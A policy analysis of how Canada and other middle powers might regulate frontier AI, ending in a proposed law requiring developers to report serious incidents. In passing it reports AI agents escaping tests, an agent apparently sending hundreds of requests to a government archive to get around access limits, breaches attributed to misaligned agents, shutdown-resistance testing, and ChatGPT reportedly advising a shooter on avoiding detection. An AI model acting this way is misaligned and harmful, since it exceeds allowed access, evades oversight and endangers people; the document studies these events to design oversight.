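Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain as additional signatories and leaves out Sakana AI. Leaders of all three countries attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch list may include participants that did not sign. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the country had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach, Elbalad News reported. The call was still open, so Britain or Sierra Leone could have signed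 late, but six is the safer count.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The EU is not on either list. The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. But 16 companies had already made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Google and Meta, so the absence of those two companies from the Paris call was a step backwards.

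Its strongest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In Europe, the companies that signed the EU's code of practice have already promised much of this. Canada has no binding standards for frontier models, so the promise will have little effect there until the Canadian government sets some.

Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could keep this promise without changing what it does. The promise to have a way of shutting models down is more useful because it covers training and internal use, where a country that only regulates sales has little influence.

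Governments agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. All the signatories favoured faster warnings about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up. Governments could answer this objection by putting the promises into law. Norway at least plans some follow-up. It will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital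 cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

The United States is also building its own coalitions. Six days after the Paris meeting, the US State Department released a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, signed by the United States, Japan, Britain and seven other countries (Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*). The declaration doesn't show that the United States asked Japan to stay out of the Paris call. In June the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition on AI risks, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

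### Shared testing

The international network of AI safety institutes already does some technical work together. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of an open-weight Llama model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A regulator in one country therefore can't rely on another country's test without knowing exactly how it was run. The Paris signatories want the network to help make results comparable.

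Some members are also working in pairs. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information about frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). A month later, Britain and Norway said they would explore closer work on testing (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

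Coordination could also keep Canada's institute from repeating British tests. Britain could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons while Canada tests whether it resists shutdown, and each could use the other's results. But the network can't make a developer provide a model for testing.

### A technology stability board

Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, want a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. On 3 December 2026 Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". He did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical (Global News, 2026).

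The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and the board cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. But its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators that have regulatory powers at home. They agree on a standard by consensus, G20 leaders usually endorse it, and each member then adopts it in its own country's rules. The board publishes reports on which countries have done so, and members review one another's progress.

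In November 2015, for example, the board set a standard for how much capital and long-term debt the world's most important banks must have available to absorb losses, so that taxpayers would not need to rescue them. The US Federal Reserve adopted a rule to that effect in December 2016, and the EU passed legislation in 2019. The board also uses publicity as a tool, and in 2011 it publicly named Libya and Venezuela for not cooperating with its review of how regulators share information.

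Peer pressure works less well when a large country hesitates. The Basel Committee, another body without binding powers, set new rules on banks' trading risks. The EU has postponed them more than once because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks feared a disadvantage.

A technology board of middle powers would find it harder to get its standards enforced than the Financial Stability Board does. The United States belongs to the Financial Stability Board, so the regulators of the largest American banks help write the standards they later enforce. No regulator on the technology board would have that authority over OpenAI or Google. Most middle powers also lack an AI regulator that can give companies orders, so their officials would have to ask parliament for new laws. The technology board could still publish which developers had given testers early access and which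 had reported their accidents.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed that middle powers try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Members would sign a binding treaty, restrict dangerous AI research at home and let others check their compliance. They would start without waiting for the United States or China, and use trade restrictions to persuade more countries to join until the pressure was great enough to bring in both superpowers. Conjecture and ControlAI argue that a middle power that does nothing is trusting the winner of the race to build superintelligence to respect its independence.

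Members would sacrifice a great deal, including some of their own AI research, and would risk a trade war, which would hurt Canada more than most. Market pressure on the companies would probably not be enough. If a developer expects half of its future profit to come from models the treaty would forbid, it will not give them up to keep a group of markets worth 32 percent. The members would therefore have to pressure the American and Chinese governments, which have much more power to retaliate than the companies do.

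The main objection is that few governments would agree to the plan. Støre and Stubb did not even ask for a slowdown. BetaKit reported that an unnamed policy adviser at an event in Ottawa in June 2026 said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, but saw this as a reason to build a coalition. The best argument for the plan is that a trade war is a small loss compared with human extinction or the end of a country's independence. This argument will persuade only governments that think superintelligence is possible and near.

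### A jointly owned frontier model

Leicht has proposed that middle powers build a frontier model themselves. He told Reed (2026) that it would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips. He expects the cost to rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay.

Leicht names Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea as possible members. The project would cost them $125 billion a year, roughly 0.4 percent of their combined economic output. If they split the bill in proportion to the size of their economies, Canada would pay about $8 billion a year. He thinks the group could afford it, but doubts that any treasury would agree to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers.

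American opposition is an even bigger problem. Washington could stop Nvidia from selling the chips, block access to the AI coding agents that now do much of the work in frontier laboratories, or retaliate in unrelated areas such as tariffs and intelligence sharing. Leicht suggests using American agents at first and building replacements as soon as possible, but he admits that the group would need some leverage to get both the agents and the chips. He thinks the project probably won't happen and would rather see middle powers make themselves useful to the American supply chain. But he thinks only a model of their own would fully protect them from being cut off.

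*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers from Canada and several European countries, makes a related proposal. It calls for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

A joint model would not make OpenAI's models safer, and it would add another competitor to the race. It could help indirectly, because a country with its own frontier model has less to fear when a foreign developer threatens to leave. Its threats to enforce a safety law would then be more credible.

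### Checking claims between the United States and China

Technically capable states might also gain influence as referees. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, starts from the difficulty of understanding AI models. Even someone with full access to a model's weights may be unable to tell why it gave a certain answer, so governments have to rely on audits, certificates and required disclosures. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines based on clinical trials without fully understanding how they work.

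The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's claims about AI. Tran argues that a country with technical skill and ties to both could certify those claims, and examines South Korea, Singapore and India as candidates. Certification would cost far less than a joint model, but the country would need excellent testers and the trust of both the United States and China.

That trust may be impossible to get. Each side would have to let foreigners near systems it treats as military secrets, and China may not trust South Korea, which hosts American troops. The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI directly, and might decide they don't need a go-between. Some of the behaviour Tran describes, such as delaying commitments in order to stay on good terms with both sides, would help the middle power more than it would help safety.

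Work on nuclear disarmament suggests a partial answer to the problem of secrecy. From 2007 Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, practised checking the dismantling of a mock warhead. Their equipment measured the radiation from a sealed container but showed inspectors only whether it matched the owner's declaration, which kept the weapon's design secret. A similar device for AI might confirm that a data centre had not run a training job above an agreed size, without revealing anything about the model. But the two countries tested their equipment only in exercises, and the United States and China would both have to let such a device into their data centres.

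## Canada's record and its choices

Canada was one of the first countries to propose an AI law, but it still has none that binds the developers of frontier models. *Finding the balance* (2026), a review by the law firm Osler, describes the rules Canada has instead. Some apply to particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, for example, Ontario employers have had to tell job applicants if they use AI to screen them. Others, such as privacy and human rights laws, apply to AI as they do to anything else. Neither kind gives the federal government a say in how a company in California trains or tests a model.

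### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" systems, including those that foreign companies offered in Canada. The company responsible for a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, publish a plain-language description of it, and notify the minister if it caused material harm or was likely to. The maximum fine for breaking these duties would have been C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

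When ChatGPT came out five months later, the bill had no rules for general-purpose systems. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to add them. Before putting a general-purpose system on the market, a developer would have had to assess the harm it could do, take steps to reduce that harm, and test whether the steps worked. The developer would also have had to try to make the system's output recognisable as AI-generated. These duties had no compute threshold, unlike the EU's heavier ones, so they would have applied to small Canadian developers too.

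Parliament never voted on the amendments. The original bill had left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies and civil society groups couldn't tell what the bill would cover. The department that promotes Canada's AI industry would also have regulated it. A Commons committee was still working through the privacy part of the bill in 2024, and the bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025. After nearly three years, it had produced no enforceable rules, as Stevenson and da Mota point out in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. A short, separate bill that defined its own terms would avoid most of these problems.

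In September 2023, while AIDA was in Parliament, the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. Companies that signed it promised to assess foreseeable harm, test their systems against attack and keep a database of incidents, which they did not have to send to anyone. The first companies to sign included Cohere but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Money for safety

Canada has been more willing to fund AI safety than to legislate for it. The 2024 budget promised C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that the institute received $50 million in the national AI strategy of June 2026, but it's unclear whether this was new money. Spread evenly, the original sum comes to C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the British institute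 spends. The Canadian institute cannot make a developer hand over a model or fix one.

The strategy, "AI for All", started with $2.7 billion, so the institute's $50 million is less than 2 percent of it. Most of the strategy aims to get Canadians to build and use AI. According to Gowling WLG, the 2026 budget reports that 19.2 percent of Canadian firms now use AI, up from 6.1 percent in 2024, so more firms would suffer if Canada lost access to American models.

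CityNews reports that Canada and Germany will invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Gowling WLG gives the shares as $150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The German share is worth C$150 million to C$160 million at C$1.50 to C$1.60 per euro, so both reports describe the same investment. Canada's share is three times the institute's $50 million.

LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that judges how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. Bengio has suggested that such a system could check what other companies' AI agents are about to do and block dangerous actions. If it works, developers everywhere could use it. But it is still at the research stage, and Canada's funding comes with no requirement that frontier developers adopt the result.

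### The planned regulator

On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act (Karadeglija, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026)). The bill would give companies that run chatbots or social media a "duty to act responsibly" and require social media platforms without sufficient safeguards to keep out under-16s (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital safety bill* (2026)).

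A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the duties. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* that the commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "billions of dollars in fines". A 3 percent penalty would reach $1 billion only for a company with worldwide revenue of more than $33 billion.

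The bill passed second reading on 29 October, and a Commons committee held hearings on it on 17 and 19 November, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech fight*. Rebel News is a right-wing outlet critical of the bill. It also reported that Josh Dehaas, a lawyer for the Canadian Constitution Foundation, warned in testimony that heavy penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The bill still has to pass the House and the Senate.

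Even if Bill C-34 passes, it will cover only part of what makes frontier models dangerous. It mainly addresses what chatbots and platforms do to their users, especially children. An agent that escapes from a test has no user, so the developer could argue that the duty doesn't apply.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

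OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Solomon on 26 February (O'Leary 2026). An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" of violence that the company required before telling the police. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who came back missed a second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

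O'Leary didn't describe the conversations. Owen and Hayes (2026), two McGill University researchers, told ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged them several times and that employees had debated whether to contact the police. The magazine Mother Jones later published details of the chats. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), ChatGPT discussed using a gun in a classroom and advised the shooter on avoiding detection. Some of these chats may have taken place after the ban, so they don't establish what the reviewers saw in June 2025.

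Victims' families have sued, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports their allegations about OpenAI's executives. The available documents establish that the company had noticed the account, considered telling the police and decided against it.

### What ministers asked for and what changed

Four federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. The next day, ministers told the company they would legislate if it did not quickly improve its safety procedures, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to by government* (2026). O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February. Global News reported that Solomon complained the letter lacked a detailed plan. On 4 March, he took further requests to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ernst lists them in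 *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

British Columbia has sought information from OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. When Attorney General Niki Sharma announced a lawsuit against the company in California, she said it had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026)). The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February and in September ordered the company to produce it. OpenAI then challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

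| Request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| A direct contact for Canadian police | Agreed |
| Local support services for users in distress | Agreed |
| Review of old flagged cases under the new criteria | Altman said this was under way |
| Canadian experts to help review high-risk cases | Agreed to assess how |
| A full report on how it will detect dangerous users | Promised |
| The chat history, for the province | Refused |
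| Documents for the provincial privacy commissioner | Challenged in court |

OpenAI may not have made its most important change in response to Canada. O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago", and that it would now report an account like the one it banned in 2025. The criteria no longer require a user to name a target, a method and a time. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the date of the change. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out almost the same criteria for users in general and did not mention Canada.

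Canada can more plausibly take credit for OpenAI's review of old cases. OpenAI could have loosened its criteria without reviewing people it had already banned, and O'Leary's letter doesn't mention such a review. The review took some staff time and could lead the company to report dangerous people to the police.

Solomon said in April that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had also gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute does not appear to have published the report.

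### Should companies have to warn the police?

David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called for a national reporting threshold because companies "cannot be trusted" to set their own. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also thinks cases like this expose the risks of self-regulation, according to OPB.

Others worry about what companies would report. Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist planning a fictional murder from someone planning a real one, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. He thinks a credible threat is visible only as a pattern across several sessions. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, notes that therapists who must warn potential victims have training and professional standards that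 AI companies lack. Osler fears that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely.

The problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them plan an attack in a given year. A filter that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could remove most of them, but they would miss some real threats, as happened at OpenAI. A duty to warn the police therefore needs a carefully chosen threshold and rules on privacy. A duty to report what a developer's own models have done is separate and need not involve anyone's private conversations.

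### A narrow law on frontier developers

Supporters of a narrow law want to regulate only the few companies that train the most powerful models. Bengio backed California's SB 1047 on similar grounds. A law limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would spare every Canadian company, and Parliament could write its definitions into the bill instead of leaving them to regulations. The law would give Ottawa a legal right to information it now has to request.

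Some in the Canadian industry oppose the idea. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said in September that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standard and then "pull up the ladder behind them". He wants rules based on what the technology can do today and in the near future. His objection is strongest against expensive duties that also apply to small companies. A high threshold would spare those companies, but Cohere could eventually cross a fixed threshold and have to comply.

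### Coordinating other countries' rules

Stevenson and da Mota think Canada should connect existing rules instead of writing another set. They argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow Canadian standards, and that trying would raise costs for Canadian companies. More than 98 percent of Canada's technology firms are small or very small, and 85 percent have fewer than ten employees, so most have nobody to handle compliance. The head of Canvass AI, a Toronto company, told a World Trade Organization committee that complying with different countries' rules was one of its biggest costs in entering new markets.

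They propose that Canada negotiate shared forms, joint sandboxes and mutual recognition, under which an assessment in one country counts in another. They still want Canadian rules where the country has particular needs, such as online harms, Indigenous data rights and the French language.

The proposal would help Canadian exporters, but it is a weaker response to the risks of frontier AI. A law that applied only to a few large foreign developers would not burden a ten-person company in Toronto. Stevenson and da Mota also describe the EU's AI Act as fully in force, although the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. Recognising another country's safety assessment does little for Canada unless the developer has to show the assessment to the Canadian government. A narrow law could require that and accept the European forms, so Canada could both legislate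 and coordinate.

### Bargaining for access

Geist, the Ottawa law professor, wants Canada to use its trade talks with the United States to secure access to frontier models. He bases his case on the June 2026 suspension, when Canadians lost access to two models without warning. Guaranteed access would protect Canadian hospitals, banks and companies. It would also make a safety law less risky to pass, because the United States would have promised not to respond by cutting Canada off.

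The promise of access might not hold when Canada needed it. The North American trade agreement lets each member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and the June order was a security measure. Canada would need a new clause limiting that exception, and Washington would probably resist it. The United States could also ask Canada not to regulate American AI companies in exchange for access. South Korea has already promised not to discriminate against American firms in its platform rules, and a similar promise from Canada could rule out a law that in practice applied only to American firms.

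### Leicht's advice to stop steering foreign developers

Leicht thinks middle powers should largely stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He addresses campaigners and funders rather than ministers, but his argument also applies to a government deciding how to use its limited influence.

He first argues that outside regulation doesn't work, because developers can ask Washington for help once a rule becomes a real burden, and AI is now too prominent for officials to settle the details quietly. He says even a Democratic president would not invite the Europeans to keep regulating American AI companies. He is just as sceptical of a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, which he thinks most of the powerful people making decisions about AI have never heard of.

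He also argues that the attempt does harm. American opponents accuse safety advocates of importing European ideas, so foreign laws make it harder to pass safety rules in the United States. Announcing a plan to constrain America from abroad provokes more resistance than letting a useful rule spread quietly. At home, advocates lose credibility when they ask a country to use up its influence over Washington on a benefit that goes mostly to the rest of the world.

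His last objection is that the effort takes people and money away from more useful work. He wants that work to include:

- **Protection against misuse.** Criminals and terrorists may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare. A government that can't regulate the models has a strong reason to pay for defences, and rearmament in Europe offers a source of money.
- **Protection against economic harm.** If AI moves income from Canadian workers to American companies, Washington can tax the companies and redistribute the money, but Ottawa mostly can't. Leicht thinks a gap in growth of 10 percentage points a year would threaten a country's future. After a decade, the faster economy would be about two and a half times as large as one that had started equal.
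- **Preventing conflict.** Countries that gain or lose an advantage through AI may be tempted to attack, and a desperate supplier of chip-making equipment might try to halt AI development by force of embargo.

Leicht thinks a middle power that became strong by pursuing its own interests might again influence how others develop AI. He also wants some safety organisations to keep their present approach, so that newer ones can publicly disagree with them.

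### How well his argument holds up

People at a closed event in Ottawa in June 2026 took a different view. BetaKit reports that one policy advocate, just back from California, said many people working on frontier models were very concerned about the pace and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". The account is second-hand and the speaker unnamed, and employees who privately want regulation don't decide whether their company fights it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since publicly asked for rules, which makes Leicht's prediction less certain for rules close to those they requested.

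Leicht is most persuasive about demands that burden developers heavily, such as a long delay before release. He offers much less against a duty that takes developers little effort and gives a government new information. He points out that California already requires some of the same transparency as the EU, but that is a better reason for Canada to ask for something California doesn't than to ask for nothing.

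His claim about a backlash is plausible but hard to test. He cites no survey or vote that measures it, and California and New York both passed frontier laws after Europe did. Competition for talent is a real problem for small advocacy groups, but it matters less to a federal government that is already setting up a digital regulator and would need only a small team to read incident reports.

Canada's own protection also depends on information from abroad. In late 2026 an apparent attack on Canadian federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The government said the attackers had used AI. Days later Solomon announced $2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence. The defenders of those systems would benefit from knowing how AI agents had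 broken into other organisations, and developers often learn this first. A law requiring developers to tell them would serve the national interest that Leicht wants governments to put first.

Some Canadian defences would be useful whether or not foreign developers cooperated. Canada could improve security for hospitals and power grids without US consent, for example. That would do less against an engineered disease that began in another country, or against the loss of control of a model far more capable than today's, so there is still a case for trying to influence foreign developers.

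### A duty to report serious incidents

The American non-profit Transluce found that an AI agent had sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, a government institution, on 28 May and 9 June 2026, apparently to collect divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Ekonomist's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka kamu sitesine saldırı girişiminde bulundu*, which relays a Global News report, says that Transluce told Canadian authorities on 28 September, 111 days after the last requests. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had found no sign of a breach. Transluce said the methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not attribute the requests to the company.

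A short law could require developers to tell Canada about such events themselves. It might look like this:

| Part of the law | Provision |
|---|---|
| Who must report | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offers an AI service in Canada |
| Recipient | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which shares each report with the AI Safety Institute |
| Trigger | A model escapes a test, or enters or tries to enter an outside system without permission; or someone steals its weights |
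| Deadline | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened, with a fuller account within 30 days |
| Penalty | Up to C$10 million for each incident the company fails to report on time |

The Cyber Centre is the best place to send reports because it already handles urgent and secret ones and can warn the owners of hospitals and power grids. The institute has the AI expertise but depends on developers' goodwill, which it might lose if it also collected evidence against them. The planned Digital Safety Commission could impose the penalty.

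The trigger should apply wherever the incident happens, including during tests and inside the company. Otherwise Canada would learn nothing from an escape in California until a similar agent attacked something in Canada. The trigger is also where Canada could add most to California's law, SB 53, which generally counts theft of weights or loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. The Canadian duty would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the opening of Medicare files in Australia, but it would cover the requests to Library and Archives Canada only if the company could tell that its agent was trying to get around an access limit.

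Small events need their own reporting rule, because 899 unusual requests may mean little until a similar pattern appears elsewhere. The law could let companies send a monthly list of minor attempts instead of reporting each one separately. The Cyber Centre could then compare lists from different developers, which no single company can do.

### Would developers obey it?

Reporting would add little work for developers. OpenAI has promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A 72-hour deadline would match New York's, so a company could often send both governments the same text.

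But a company might want to hide its worst incidents. OpenAI agreed to most of Solomon's requests but refused to give British Columbia the chat history, which could help the people suing OpenAI. A company has a financial reason to report only if reporting costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The following figures are invented.

| How the law works | Cost of reporting | Chance of getting caught | Fine must exceed |
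|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa publishes every report | C$2 million | 20% | C$10 million |
| Ottawa keeps the details confidential | C$0.5 million | 20% | C$2.5 million |
| Confidential, with protection for whistleblowers | C$0.5 million | 50% | C$1 million |

If Canada guaranteed confidentiality and protected whistleblowers, it could deter companies from hiding information with a modest fine, rather than the 3 percent of worldwide revenue that the Digital Safety Commission might be able to charge under other laws. Even with confidentiality, Parliament could require the Cyber Centre to publish yearly totals, and victims could obtain evidence through ordinary court procedures.

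Canada would also need a way to collect the fine. Global News reported in February that OpenAI had no Canadian office, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. The law should therefore require each company to appoint a representative in Canada, as South Korea's does, and allow the regulator to recover unpaid fines from the company's Canadian revenue.

As in the EU, a company with poor monitoring could miss an escape and still obey the law. Starting the reporting deadline when the company has "good reason to believe" something happened would at least stop it from ignoring an obvious warning.

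### Would Washington object?

A reporting duty would cost American companies far less than the digital services tax would have. The Cyber Centre already exchanges threat information with American agencies and could offer to share the reports with them.

Washington could still call the law discriminatory, since all or nearly all of the companies above the threshold today would be American. Canada could answer that the law would also apply to a Chinese or Canadian company that crossed the threshold. The administration might also object to a foreign government receiving details of security failures inside American laboratories, especially if a model is used for military work. Canada could let companies leave out technical details that American law forbids them to share, as long as they still report that the incident occurred and warn of any danger to Canada.

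Canada could reduce the risk further by consulting Washington on the form before passing the law. A bill that also included EU-style fines or a right to block releases would be harder to defend.

### Could other countries copy it?

Other countries could have their existing cybersecurity agencies receive the reports. Australia has a particular reason to be interested after the Medicare incident, and Britain is already considering compulsory incident reports. Both could keep the trigger and deadline and change only the recipient.

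The law would also produce results soon enough for others to judge. Within a year Canada could publish how many reports it had received, how quickly they came, and whether any had led someone to fix a weakness. A low count could mean either that few incidents had happened or that companies were hiding them. Canada could check which by comparing the reports with incidents that groups such as Transluce find on their own.

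A government that receives Canada's reports might decide it doesn't need its own law. Britain and Canada have agreed to share information about frontier risks, so Britain could learn of an escape without legislating. It would then depend on Canada to collect the reports, and would lose them if American pressure led Canada to repeal the reporting duty.
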